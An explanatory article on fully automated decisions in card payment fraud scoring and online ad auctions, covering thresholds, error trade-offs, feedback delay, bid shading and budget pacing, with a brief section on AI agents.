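# Industries where fully automated decisions became standard, and what sustained them

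## What it means to decide without human review

When a customer pays for groceries by card, the issuing bank's computer approves or refuses the purchase before the customer has put the card away, without anyone at the bank looking at it. On the Visa network, software first checks the purchase for signs of fraud, partly against up to two years of the account's history. It checks more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials* page. Visa sends the resulting risk score to the bank, whose system approves the purchase, declines it or flags it for follow-up with the account holder. Mastercard's scoring step takes under 50 milliseconds, by the company's own account in FF News' *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI*.

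An approval like this is a fully automated decision, meaning a single decision that takes effect before any person has looked at it. Such decisions are now standard in card payments, online advertising, airline seat sales, high-frequency trading (in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second) and a large part of insurance claims. Airlines' yield management systems were already deciding seat prices in the early 1980s, according to CIO's *Decision Evolution*, a column from the mid-2000s. Most business software of the period did not make decisions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, the "decision support" tools of the 1970s helped managers to analyse data, but the managers made the decisions and used separate programs to carry them out. Automated decision systems analyse the data, make the decision and carry it out without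 a person in between.

In these five industries, machines took over less than "fully automated" implies. An explanation of why they could remove the human reviewer, while many other industries kept one, has to start with exactly what the machines took over.

### Three ways of dividing the work

In the most cautious arrangement, every case gets prior review, meaning that a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Software may still gather the facts or recommend an answer. Under management by exception, the system decides ordinary cases and sends only unusual or risky ones to people. The review threshold is the score, amount or rule that determines which cases a person sees. In a third arrangement, people see no individual cases. They choose the decision rule (the model, limits and settings that produce each decision) and then watch totals, such as the share of purchases refused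 or the money lost to fraud in a week.

One company can use all three. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing based on thirty interviews with executives, describes the telecommunications firm One New Zealand. AI systems resolve more than 60 percent of the questions that customers ask in the company's app, within limits that managers set. For riskier decisions like these, the briefing recommends that people handle the exceptions. For routine, reversible decisions, it recommends automation, with a process owner who watches for patterns. The customer lists that an AI system draws up for marketing campaigns belong to this routine class, but staff still check them before launching a campaign because they are still building confidence in the system. Even when the risk is low, people apparently need to see a system work before they stop reviewing its decisions.

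Management by exception may be the most common of the three. The consultancy Blue Polaris, in *Human in the Loop for Exceptions*, calls it probably the most common among its own clients, though this is an impression rather than a survey result. Those clients want a high rate of straight-through processing, meaning that a transaction or claim goes from receipt to payment with no manual step. Blue Polaris is much less fond of having a computer recommend a decision and a person accept or overrule it, since the person may have to answer very quickly and without the chance to investigate. An approval with a person's name on it is therefore weak evidence that a person decided, which makes it hard to measure how much human review an industry has. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the broader point that arrangements with a human in the loop can fail for reasons outside the human's control.

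The three arrangements look like different systems, but they can be settings of the same one. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the decision rule of a fraud department with a score S between 0 and 1 and two thresholds, a low one L and a high one H:

- if S is at or below L, approve;
- if S lies between L and H, send the case to an analyst;
- if S is at or above H, block.

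If L is below every possible score and H is above every one, people review every case. As the two thresholds move closer together, analysts review a smaller share of cases. When the thresholds meet, people no longer review individual cases, only the rule and the totals. Every case outside the band between L and H is a fully automated decision, whatever the firm calls the system as a whole.

Sending a middle band of cases to an analyst is useful only where those cases can wait, and a customer at a till needs an immediate answer. Visa sells banks a tool whose rules can decline a purchase during authorization and which creates fraud alerts within seconds. By the time someone opens an alert, the system has usually already approved or declined the purchase.

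In a "fully automated" system, software makes each decision, but people usually still set the decision rule. When Mastercard introduced a new scoring system in 2016, CU Times (2016) reported that the card issuer would act on the score using alert and decline thresholds, which someone has to define. In *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, Michael Ross and James Taylor call this a move from making decisions to making "decisions about decisions". People specify less of the rule when a model learns from data. Nobody writes down the weights of a neural network, but people still have to specify the task, the measure of success and the training data, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) explain in *What can machine learning do?*. People are more involved at airlines, where analysts adjust the demand forecasts and sometimes overrule the system's output, a change known as an analyst override. People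 in these industries now make fewer judgments, but each matters more because one change to a threshold or forecast can alter every decision that follows it.

### Two kinds of error, and the wait to discover them

Any system that sorts cases can let a bad one through or stop a good one. In card payments, the first error occurs when the bank approves a fraudulent purchase. This often leads to a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder or the card's bank disputes it. The second error is a false decline, in which the bank refuses a legitimate purchase as suspected fraud. Deng measures the two errors separately, as the probability of fraud among approved cases and the probability of a legitimate purchase among blocked ones, and has the organization set a different limit for each.

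For a given model, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other, and when bad cases are rare, a rule can refuse far more good cases than bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million purchases are fraudulent, and that a rule catches 700 of them while refusing only half a percent of the good ones. It refuses 4,995 good purchases, about seven for every fraud it stops. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how much harm each error does, and the customers who are wrongly refused may not be the people who save money when fraud is stopped.

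Prior review is meant to catch either error before it does harm. Later correction lets the decision take effect and repairs any error afterwards, through a refund, an appeal or a chargeback. All five industries rely heavily on later correction, which works only if somebody notices the error, the effect can be reversed, and somebody pays for the repair.

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and reliable knowledge of whether it was right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this interval a "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months or years in some clinical settings. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives more exact figures from a working fraud-detection system. The system blocked only 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day, and it took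 a week to ten days to block a large majority of them. More than 90 percent of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraudulent one.

A bank never learns whether some of its automated fraud decisions were correct. Its investigators can check only a small number of alerts, so it depends on customers to report other fraud, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their statements. Blocked purchases are even harder to learn from, because the bank can't observe whether they were legitimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these missing outcomes as a separate problem from outcomes that arrive late. A firm that counts only the errors it hears about will therefore tend to underestimate how many good customers it turns away.

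Deng proves that a firm's data alone cannot guarantee that today's error rate is below any limit short of 100 percent. One can construct two worlds that agree on everything the firm has observed so far, including every outcome that has come in, such that every automated decision still awaiting its outcome is right in one world and wrong in the other. The firm therefore has to add an assumption, such as a cap on how fast the risk can change. It can also get fresher evidence by having analysts audit a random sample of the cases it would otherwise automate. In simulations on three public datasets, which assumed that risk did not drift, Deng's procedure automated 84.4, 67.4 and 81.3 percent of events. The analysts' workload still came to 24.1, 46.0 and 43.1 percent, so the procedure saved less labour than its automation rates suggest. Each pair of figures adds up to more than 100 because the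 workload includes the audits as well as the cases in the middle band.

### Four explanations to test

Writers on automated decisions usually cite four conditions to explain why people stop reviewing decisions in advance: deadlines too short for a person to meet, too many cases to staff, a limit on the loss from each error, and fast feedback. These explanations are still hypotheses, based mostly on the judgment of researchers and practitioners.

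The simplest reason to decide without human review is a deadline. If the answer is due before a person could read the case, nobody can review it before the decision is made. CIO noted that automated systems mostly served decisions that firms had to make "frequently and very rapidly", and Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, list speed among five factors that distinguish human from AI decision making. But the deadline may itself be a result of automation, because shops and exchanges build their routines around millisecond answers once machines can provide them. Insurance claims are a useful test of the deadline explanation, since a claimant does not stand at a counter waiting for the reply.

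High volume favors automation because of what human review would cost. Visa's annual report lists 329 billion transactions on its cards in fiscal 2025, an average of 901 million a day. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take about 15 million hours a day, or nearly 1.9 million people working eight-hour shifts. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 1* cites Ross and Taylor's view that real-time and higher-volume decisions need some automation, which is hard to dispute for card payments. Volume explains why people cannot review every case, but not why they review almost none or which ones they should review. Those depend on how much a review costs compared with how much it saves. A business with many cases, each worth a great deal, could hire more people to review them.

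A bounded loss is a known ceiling on what one wrong decision, or a run of them, can cost. Where the ceiling is low, a firm can treat errors as an expense and skip human review. Dhar (2016), in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, gives the best-known version of this argument. He plots decisions by predictability and cost per error, and draws a rising line between those fit for machines and those fit for people. The more an error costs, the more predictable the problem has to be for a machine to handle it. High-frequency trading and online advertising fall on the machines' side because each error costs little, while predicting diabetes stays with doctors. Dhar based the map on 25 years of building prediction systems, and did not measure the positions on it. A larger weakness is that the map considers the cost of each error separately. The definition above includes runs of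 wrong decisions because a system can repeat a low-cost error thousands of times before anyone notices, and the losses add up.

Fast feedback is supposed to replace human review by letting a firm correct a rule before it repeats a mistake many times. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell included clear feedback and tolerance for error among eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. They also observed that spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes. They were asking whether a machine could learn a task well, which is slightly different from whether a firm would stop checking its answers. Parts of their list are also dated, such as the criterion that tasks should not require long chains of reasoning. Card payments meet the condition of fast feedback only loosely, since most defrauded cards stay open for more than a day after the first fraud.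 Perhaps "fast" should mean fast compared with the rate at which losses build up, in which case feedback and bounded loss are hard to separate.

Comparing the five industries can partly separate these explanations. A condition was not necessary if prior review disappeared somewhere without it, and not sufficient if people kept reviewing where it held. Law and liability may matter as much as any of the four.

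### Decision rules and AI agents

The automated systems in these industries combine written rules (refuse any purchase above the card's limit), statistical models that turn past cases into a score or a forecast, and optimization, which searches for the choice with the best expected result, such as how many cheap seats to sell on a flight. Most are not the kind of AI now in the news. Newer techniques have changed the models more than the way these parts are combined. CDO Magazine's *Mastercard Builds AI Foundation Model to Power Payments, Security and Personalization* (2026) reports that Mastercard is developing a large model trained on billions of transactions, but that it predicts patterns in structured payment data and the company describes it as an "insights engine" rather than a chatbot.

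An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires a language model that keeps a memory across interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools and can act without human approval of each step. Every step an agent takes without approval is a fully automated decision, like the one in the card purchase, and one task may contain hundreds of them.

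An agent's steps vary much more than card approvals do, though. A card system chooses among two or three answers, whereas an agent can do whatever its tools permit. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts agents, which can devise a trading strategy and carry it out, with older software that only executes trades. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools that change something in the outside world, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, so these figures show what people equipped their agents to do, not how often the agents did it. Most of these tools are for medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but some move money, so the most damage one wrong step can do depends on which tools the agent has.

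## Card payments: approving or refusing a purchase while the customer waits

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends an authorization request to the acquirer, the bank or other firm that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer forwards it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the purchase and the answer returns by the same route, all within seconds, according to MEA Finance's *Visa modernizes payment processing for acquirers*. An approval puts a hold on part of the customer's balance or credit, and the shop collects the money over the following days.

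### What the bank sees, and how long it has

The request includes the amount, the date and time, the type of shop and its location. The network adds its fraud score before passing the request to the bank. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models*, a VentureBeat article from February 2026, says a transaction goes from the customer's tap, through Mastercard's scoring system, to the issuing bank in under 300 milliseconds. The bank's system then combines the score with the bank's own fraud rules and basic checks, such as whether the account is open and has enough money.

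The bank answers with a short code. In Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), 00 means approved, 51 means insufficient funds and 55 means a wrong PIN, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the bank suspects fraud. A bank can also approve part of the amount, such as $75 of a $100 request.

The time limit is easiest to see at payment processors that let other businesses issue cards. Stripe first checks that the business has enough money to cover the purchase, then sends the request to the business's server. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, the server has 2 seconds to approve or decline, after which Stripe applies a default that the business chose in advance. If the business has not set up a server to answer, Stripe approves the purchase, as its *Issuing authorizations* explains. Another processor, Increase, allows 4 seconds to fetch the details, make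 the decision and send the answer, according to its *Real-time decisions*. A person might be able to press a button in that time, but could not investigate the purchase.

If a bank answers too late, Mastercard sends the request to stand-in processing, a backup system that answers on the bank's behalf, or to another backup that the bank has named. Stand-in processing is as old as Visa's network, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, and each issuer chooses its own settings. In most regions, Mastercard requires banks to use stand-in processing, holds them liable for whatever it approves, and sets minimum spending limits for it, so they can't set it to refuse everything. Mastercard can also charge a bank $15,000 or more if the bank's authorization system fails too often.

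Under these rules, a bank has no practical way to hold a suspicious purchase until an analyst is free. The card companies set the deadline themselves. According to Nilson Report, the backup is meant to protect the reputation of the bank and the card brand by ensuring that a customer always gets an answer.

### Telephone calls, floor limits and threshold rules

Customers used to wait much longer. In *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014), an executive at the analytics company FICO recalls store clerks telephoning for approval of a card purchase. Calling about every small purchase would have been slow and expensive, so shops had floor limits, amounts below which they could accept a card without asking the bank. Below that limit, the clerk might only check the card number against a printed list of stolen cards. Similarly, Mastercard still allows chip cards to approve some purchases offline,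 up to a limit stored in the terminal.

Even in the telephone era, bank staff reviewed only some purchases in advance. They could check that the account was in good standing but had little way to tell whether the customer was really the cardholder. Electronic terminals later let the bank's computer make the same basic checks on every purchase.

Fraud detection came afterwards, and at first it depended on customers. Banks closed an account when the cardholder reported the card lost or stolen. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), a patent filed in 1992, explains that this did nothing about counterfeit cards or cards stolen from the mail, since the cardholder might not notice the fraud until the next monthly statement. The patent also describes how banks tried to find fraud sooner with simple threshold rules, which flagged an account when, for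 example, one variable was above X and another was above Y.

Such rules were easy to program but produced many false alarms. In a hypothetical example from the patent, one choice of X and Y catches 20 percent of frauds, with 200 false alarms for each real one. A different choice reduces the false alarms to 20 for each fraud but catches only 8 percent. The rules compared one variable at a time with a threshold, so they missed combinations that are suspicious only together. Buying electronics or shopping in another state may be normal for a customer, but doing both at three in the morning is not. Banks also had to rebuild the rules often, as criminals changed their methods.

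A neural network can learn such combinations from examples. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, passes the sums through several layers and produces a score. During training, a program compares the score with the known answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Chase was trying the technique on card fraud by February 1990, judging from an *American Banker* headline that Gopinathan and colleagues cite.

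### The Mellon Bank study

Ghosh and Reilly (1994) reported the best-known early test in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*. Both worked for Nestor, which developed the neural network, and they used data from Mellon Bank. They trained the network on 450,000 transactions with known outcomes, which included mail-order fraud and fraud with lost, stolen and counterfeit cards and cards that never reached the customer. They then tested it on about 2 million transactions from a later two-month period. This is a fairer test than reusing the training data, because a bank has to apply a model to purchases made after those it was trained on.

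Under Mellon's old rules, staff reviewed about 750 accounts a day and found about one fraud a week. That is 3,750 to 5,250 reviews per fraud, depending on whether they worked five or seven days a week. Reviewers probably could not stay attentive through thousands of innocent accounts. With the network, about 50 reviews a day covered nearly 40 percent of the fraudulent transactions.

The workload fell by 93 percent while the bank found far more fraud. However, the old rules were so poor that almost any competent model would have looked good by comparison, and at 50 reviews a day the network still missed more than half of the fraudulent transactions. The results also come from one bank and from people whose employer had a product to sell. Still, the improvement is much too large for these weaknesses to explain.

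At first the Mellon system scored purchases every two hours, after the bank had approved them. The network changed which accounts people then examined, but it did not replace anyone who had been approving purchases.

Ghosh and Reilly also compared two ways to act on a high score. The bank could block the first suspicious purchase, which required a score before approval, or it could let that purchase through and block only later ones. Suppose a thief makes five purchases of $200 and the network flags the second as suspicious. The bank loses $200 if it blocks that purchase and $400 if it blocks only the later ones. If a thief makes one large purchase and throws the card away, blocking later purchases saves nothing. They favoured deciding in real time because it also saves the money in the first suspicious purchase.

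Blocking later purchases is still valuable, since most defrauded accounts in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* had another transaction within a day. It also gives an analyst time to telephone the customer before the bank blocks anything, an advantage that a comparison of fraud losses leaves out. In real time, every false alarm means the bank refuses a legitimate purchase. A score that is accurate enough for choosing whom to call may not be accurate enough for refusing a purchase, so the move to real time made accuracy much more important.

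### Falcon and the pooling of data

HNC Software, a San Diego company, introduced its fraud-detection system Falcon in September 1992. A 1993 press release from Visa and HNC (in Strickland, 1993, *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*) describes Falcon as a real-time system that ran on the issuers' own premises and compared each purchase with the cardholder's usual pattern.

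The HNC patent, which Gopinathan and colleagues filed in the same month, shows what real time required. They describe three versions of the system:

- The batch version scores the day's purchases at night and flags suspicious accounts, so that the bank can refuse later purchases.
- The semi-real-time version scores each purchase immediately after approval, so that at most one high-scoring purchase gets through before the system flags the account.
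- The real-time version scores the purchase before approval and can stop it.

The real-time version had to avoid searching through months of transactions while the customer waited. The inventors therefore stored a profile for each customer, a single record that summarizes past behaviour. It holds figures such as average spending, the usual number of days between purchases and how often the customer shops on weekday evenings. When a request arrives, the system reads this record and feeds it to the neural network along with the details of the new purchase.

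The averages in the profile are moving averages, which give more weight to recent behaviour. In a standard moving average,

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest value,

where α is the weight on the latest value. For a profile that is at least six months old and updated monthly, the patent sets α at 1/6. If a customer's average is $600 a month and the latest month comes to $1,200, the new average is $700. The real-time version updates the profile after every transaction and makes α depend on the time since the last one. The system never needs to look up the old purchases again.

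Training the network was harder for a single bank because fraud is rare. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank needs 10 million labelled transactions to obtain 10,000 examples of fraud (Siegel, 2024). A small bank may not have that many, and it has no examples of a method that criminals have so far used only against other banks. In 1992 a small group of competing banks therefore agreed to combine their data through HNC, which FICO bought ten years later. The consortium now has more than 9,000 banks, and Falcon screens the transactions of 2.6 billion cards, about two-thirds of the world's total.

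A bank that wants to use Falcon must contribute its own data. Siegel thinks banks now have to take part to stay competitive, and that doing so puts them on a more equal footing, since the smallest bank gets the same model as the largest. Pooling has a drawback he does not discuss. If most banks use the same model, they are likely to share its mistakes, so a customer whose legitimate habits look suspicious to one bank may look suspicious to many.

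The labels come mainly from cardholders who complain about charges they did not make. FICO counts a transaction as fraud only if the cardholder has formally certified it as such. This saves banks most of the cost of having experts label examples, but people are less likely to go through the process for a small amount, so the model learns less about small frauds. Siegel finds this tolerable because small frauds cost less. He also explains that banks can learn from the frauds they miss because each one loses them a limited amount of money, whereas a self-driving car cannot learn about red lights by driving through them.

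### The models now in use

Falcon's basic design, in which a neural network scores each purchase against a stored profile, has lasted for more than thirty years. According to Dark Reading, Visa's 2013 upgrade mainly added more transaction history to each account's profile and more neural networks to analyse it. When Visa announced that its system prevented about $25 billion of fraud a year, more than 8,000 financial institutions in 129 countries were using it.

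Mastercard's current system, Decision Intelligence Pro, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of items while keeping a running summary of the earlier ones. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* describes the design as an "inverse recommender". A shopping site's recommender predicts what a customer might want next. Mastercard's network learns which merchants the same people tend to buy from, and can then estimate how well a new purchase fits the cardholder's pattern. Unusual purchases are not always fraudulent, and a search for outliers alone would miss many frauds because careful thieves make purchases that look normal.

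The network is only one component. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a platform that runs every transaction through several models in parallel and applies thousands of written rules within tens of milliseconds. One product, Safety Net, is meant to stop catastrophic fraud against a bank, and another lets banks add their own rules. Mastercard says its cloud service, which handles more than 150 billion transactions a year, takes 100 to 120 milliseconds on average. This is at least twice the 50 milliseconds for Decision Intelligence Pro, perhaps because the two figures cover different parts of the process.

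Visa has added a separate score for attacks in which criminals test large numbers of card details to find ones that work. The model was trained on more than 15 billion transactions and returns a score in 20 milliseconds, according to Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article that Visa sponsored. That is about twenty times as long as Visa's main score takes, but a small part of the 2 or 4 seconds that some processors allow a server. Much larger models could run in that time, so accuracy and the cost of running a model billions of times are probably tighter constraints than speed.

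Card fraud in the United States has fallen since the early 1990s, but it is unclear how much of the fall the models caused. Horan puts fraud at about 18 cents per $100 of card payments in 1992 and close to 5 cents in 2014, a fall of about 72 percent. Siegel credits Falcon with reducing American losses by more than 70 percent and calculates a saving of around $20 billion a year. If he relied on the same before-and-after comparison, his estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including other security measures and the kinds of purchases people made. He also starts from a much higher fraud rate, writing that almost 1 percent of credit card transactions were fraudulent in 1992, more than five times Horan's rate. The two may have counted different cards or measured different things, but the estimated saving depends heavily on which starting rate is used.

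Total fraud losses have not fallen. Siegel gives worldwide losses of $28.58 billion for 2021, and Mastercard's *Transaction Fraud Decisioning for Issuers* (2025) cites a forecast of $425 billion for 2023 to 2032, an average of $42.5 billion a year. People also spend much more by card now, so losses can rise while the share of spending lost to fraud falls. That share is a better measure of how well the models work than the total, which shows how much criminals take.

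Visa now claims that its system prevents $28 billion of fraud a year, almost as much as Siegel's figure for card-fraud losses worldwide. Nobody can observe prevented fraud directly, so any estimate has to assume how many of the refused purchases were fraudulent and how much more the thieves would have spent. The figure may be right, but Visa is estimating the value of its own product and gives only "VisaNet data" as its source.

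### How often banks refuse good customers

The evidence on false declines is even weaker, although human reviewers might have been most useful for catching these errors. Visa claims in Axios that its score for card-testing attacks has cut false declines by 85 percent. The article does not give the number of false declines before or after, so many customers or very few could still be wrongly refused.

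In a case study of one issuer in Latin America and the Caribbean, Visa reports that the bank's false-positive ratio fell by 90 percent by number of transactions and 70 percent by amount within eight months of the bank adopting Visa's rule-writing tool. The ratio compares false alarms with real frauds, so it can fall because there are fewer false alarms or because the bank catches more fraud. The smaller improvement by amount suggests that the remaining false alarms were for larger purchases, where a refusal is likely to matter more to the customer. Visa also sells the tool, and sellers rarely choose disappointed clients for their case studies.

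PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* cites an unnamed study in which 51 percent of people whose bank had wrongly refused a purchase paid with a different card instead. These customers may have suffered only a moment's embarrassment, but their bank lost the purchase to a competitor. A wrong refusal can do much more harm to someone who has only one card or is far from home.

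The same figure raises a problem for training. Siegel argues that false declines correct themselves in Falcon's data, because customers often act to get a blocked purchase approved. But customers who use another card instead may never contact the bank, and the refused purchase can then go into the training data as a fraud that the system stopped. If about half of customers react this way, a bank could be training its next model to repeat many of the current one's mistakes. A later section discusses how firms can find out whether their refusals were correct.

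None of these figures is a false-decline rate, the share of legitimate purchases that banks refuse as suspected fraud. Without one, we can say that card systems are fast and that fraud losses are a small share of spending, but not that the systems treat honest customers well. The networks put some pressure on banks to approve transactions. Mastercard requires banks to approve at least 70 percent of cash withdrawals on its credit cards. In parts of Europe, when a purchase carries a marker for a low-risk merchant, the bank may not automatically decline it or demand extra proof of identity unless its own monitoring suggests a high risk of fraud or the card has reached its limits for small payments. Both rules restrict correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

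### What fraud staff still do

The remaining staff work mostly on what happens before and after each purchase is approved or refused. The patent by Gopinathan and colleagues includes sketches of an analyst's screens from the early 1990s. One shows the cutoff score and how many accounts are above it. Others show a suspicious account's purchases over the past day, week and six months, along with the customer's telephone numbers and the best time to call. The analyst decides what to do about the account and records the decision in a form. Visa now sells banks case-management software for the same kind of work.

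Analysts also need to know why a purchase received a high score. Falcon attaches reason codes, such as an unusually rapid series of purchases, which analysts use to decide where to look first, but these reasons are estimates. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* compares the company's own method with LIME, a widely used alternative that makes small changes to a model's inputs and tracks how the score changes. Among the high-scoring fraud cases in the sample, the two methods gave the same top three reasons in only 11 percent, and agreed on two of the three in another 53 percent. FICO concluded that its own method was better, partly because LIME sometimes cited events that had not happened, such as declined PINs on an account with no PIN declines. An analyst who relies on the wrong reason may question the customer about the wrong purchase, or clear an account too quickly.

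Other staff watch the system as a whole. Visa runs a risk operations centre around the clock to look for attacks on its network, according to Axios. Mastercard reserves the right to have its stand-in system decline some or all requests from a whole range of card numbers when it detects fraud there, which can refuse many honest customers at once. Bank staff set the thresholds, write new rules when criminals change their methods, and decide when to retrain a model. They will also have to allow for new patterns such as purchases made by AI agents on a cardholder's behalf.

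## Online advertising: bidding for each page view by machine

When someone opens a web page that carries advertising, dozens of companies may compete for the space, and their computers have to estimate its value before the page finishes loading.

### From bulk orders to auctions

Advertisers at first bought online space in bulk. According to *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (2013), they signed contracts with publishers for the best space from 1994, and ad networks sold the leftover space from 1996. A buyer and a seller negotiated a price for a large number of impressions, each a single showing of an ad to one person. They reviewed the order as a whole, and nobody looked at each impression. The networks already used targeting rules to match ads with pages and users.

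Real-time bidding created millions of small decisions where there had been one large one, rather than taking a decision away from a human reviewer. Bulk prices were crude because impressions on the same website can differ in value to the same buyer. In the late 2000s, exchanges such as Right Media, DoubleClick's AdX and AppNexus began to auction impressions one at a time, according to PPC Land. Each had its own technical interface until six companies started OpenRTB, a shared format, in November 2010. Its first version covered only block lists, which companies use to rule out unwanted matches in advance. Bid requests were added a few months later.

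### One auction, step by step

1. A person opens a page, and the publisher's site asks an exchange for an ad.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to the bidders. It typically describes the page, the device and the user, and can set a minimum price and a time limit. Most bidders are demand-side platforms, companies whose software buys for many advertisers at once.
3. Each platform checks which of its campaigns want this user, predicts how likely the user is to click or buy, and calculates a bid. It can also decline.
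4. The exchange ignores late bids, picks a winner from the rest and notifies it.
5. The winner's ad appears on the page, and a separate notice tells the bidder to record the spending.

Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for bids, depending on the ad format and type of auction. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (Pan, Kitts and colleagues, 2020) describes a bidding system that has 100 milliseconds to respond and receives millions of requests per second at peak times. A bidder that misses the deadline loses only the chance to buy, so advertising doesn't need stand-in systems like those that respond when a bank is too slow.

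The volume is also far larger than in card payments. PubMatic, one of many companies that run these auctions, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, roughly 3,000 times the number of transactions on Visa's cards. One page view can generate several requests, but there would still be too many for people to review even if pages could load more slowly.

Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn also hold auctions inside their own services, where the same company runs the auction and bids on advertisers' behalf. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) explains that the highest bid doesn't necessarily win on LinkedIn, because the system ranks ads by both the bid and the predicted quality of the match, such as the probability of a click.

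### Pricing a page view

Suppose that a sale is worth $40 to an advertiser. The platform's model predicts a 0.2 percent chance that this user will click on the ad, and a 3 percent chance that a click will lead to a sale. The page view is then worth

0.002 × 0.03 × $40 = $0.0024,

or $2.40 per thousand, the unit in which the industry quotes prices.

The calculation is only as accurate as the predictions. If a bidder predicts a 0.2 percent chance of a click and the true chance is 0.1 percent, the view is worth half what the bidder calculated. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because a bidder is more likely to win the views it overvalues.

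Until 2018 or 2019, most exchanges charged the winner the second-highest bid, usually plus one cent. Under that rule, an advertiser could safely bid the full $2.40. The exchanges then switched to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. One reason was that publishers had begun to offer each impression in several auctions at once, and the second-price rule did not work across them. Another was that buyers wanted prices they could check.

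In a first-price auction, an advertiser that bids the full value makes no profit when it wins. A lower bid leaves more profit but wins less often. The bidder therefore looks for the bid *b* that maximizes

(V − b) × probability of winning with b,

where V is the value of the view. Suppose that the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $4 per thousand:

| Bid per thousand | Profit if it wins | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
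|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $1.60 | 20% | $0.32 |
| $1.20 | $1.20 | 30% | $0.36 |
| $1.60 | $0.80 | 40% | $0.32 |
| $2.40 | $0.00 | 60% | $0.00 |

The best bid is $1.20, half the impression's value of $2.40. If rivals never bid less than $1, the best bid rises to $1.70, halfway between $1 and $2.40. Real rivals' bids are less regular, so Pan and colleagues at Verizon Media trained a model on a week of past auctions to predict the chance of winning at each price. Lowering bids in this way, known as bid shading, cut the price per impression by about 45 percent.

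Some exchanges offered to shade, or lower, their customers' bids, although exchanges generally earn more when prices are higher. The one service that Pan and colleagues tried usually lowered bids to about 90 percent of their original level. Both programs made the same kind of decision automatically, but they had different owners and probably different aims.

### How a budget limits the damage

An advertiser with $1,000 to spend could win about 833,000 impressions at $1.20 per thousand. Without control over timing, its software might buy them all in the first few hours. Budget pacing spreads the spending over the campaign. A pacing system makes a spending plan, compares it with actual spending and corrects the difference in near real time, as *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) describes. If the plan allows $50 by noon and the campaign has already spent $65, the system slows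 the spending.

A bidder can pace a campaign's spending by skipping some auctions or by changing its bids, the two methods that *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) distinguishes. The second method makes pacing part of the price calculation. The bidder in *An Efficient Deep Distribution Network for Bid Shading in First-Price Auctions* (2021) values each view by combining the predicted click or purchase rate with a signal that reflects how the campaign's spending is going.

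The budget is the clearest example so far of a limit on losses. A bad model might waste the whole $1,000, but only by making hundreds of thousands of bad purchases, and then it has to stop. Campaigns can slightly exceed their budgets, which Chen calls over-delivery and treats as an engineering problem in its own right. Still, an advertiser can limit its losses in advance more precisely than a bank can when it approves card purchases.

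### What people still decide

People set the budget and the goal, and design the ads or the rules for assembling them. Agencies also choose the audience, limit how often one person sees an ad, and adjust how aggressively the software bids, according to AdExchanger's *The Programmatic Auction Is Changing In Real Time*. Staff write the exclusion lists and negotiate with publishers and technology companies.

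Choosing which platforms and ad space to bid on can matter more than any improvement in the bidding model. Georgia-Pacific, a paper-products company, had been buying through more than 30 sell-side platforms, which offer publishers' ad space to bidders. The platforms often offered the same space. The company cut their number by roughly 80 percent and began to evaluate ad space before bidding. *Faster Buying Won't Fix Programmatic Waste* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that prices per thousand impressions fell by 17 to 44 percent, depending on the brand and period. The figures come from the participants, and prices may have fallen partly for other reasons.

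Many of the purchases that count as automated also begin with a human negotiation. EMARKETER's *FAQ on programmatic advertising* estimates that "programmatic" buying accounted for about 92 percent of US digital display spending in 2025, or more than $180 billion. The term covers any ad that software buys or delivers without a manual order, and includes three quite different arrangements:

- In programmatic direct deals, one buyer and one seller agree on a price beforehand, and sometimes on a quantity. There is no auction.
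- In private marketplaces, a publisher invites selected advertisers to bid.
- In the open exchange, anyone can bid.

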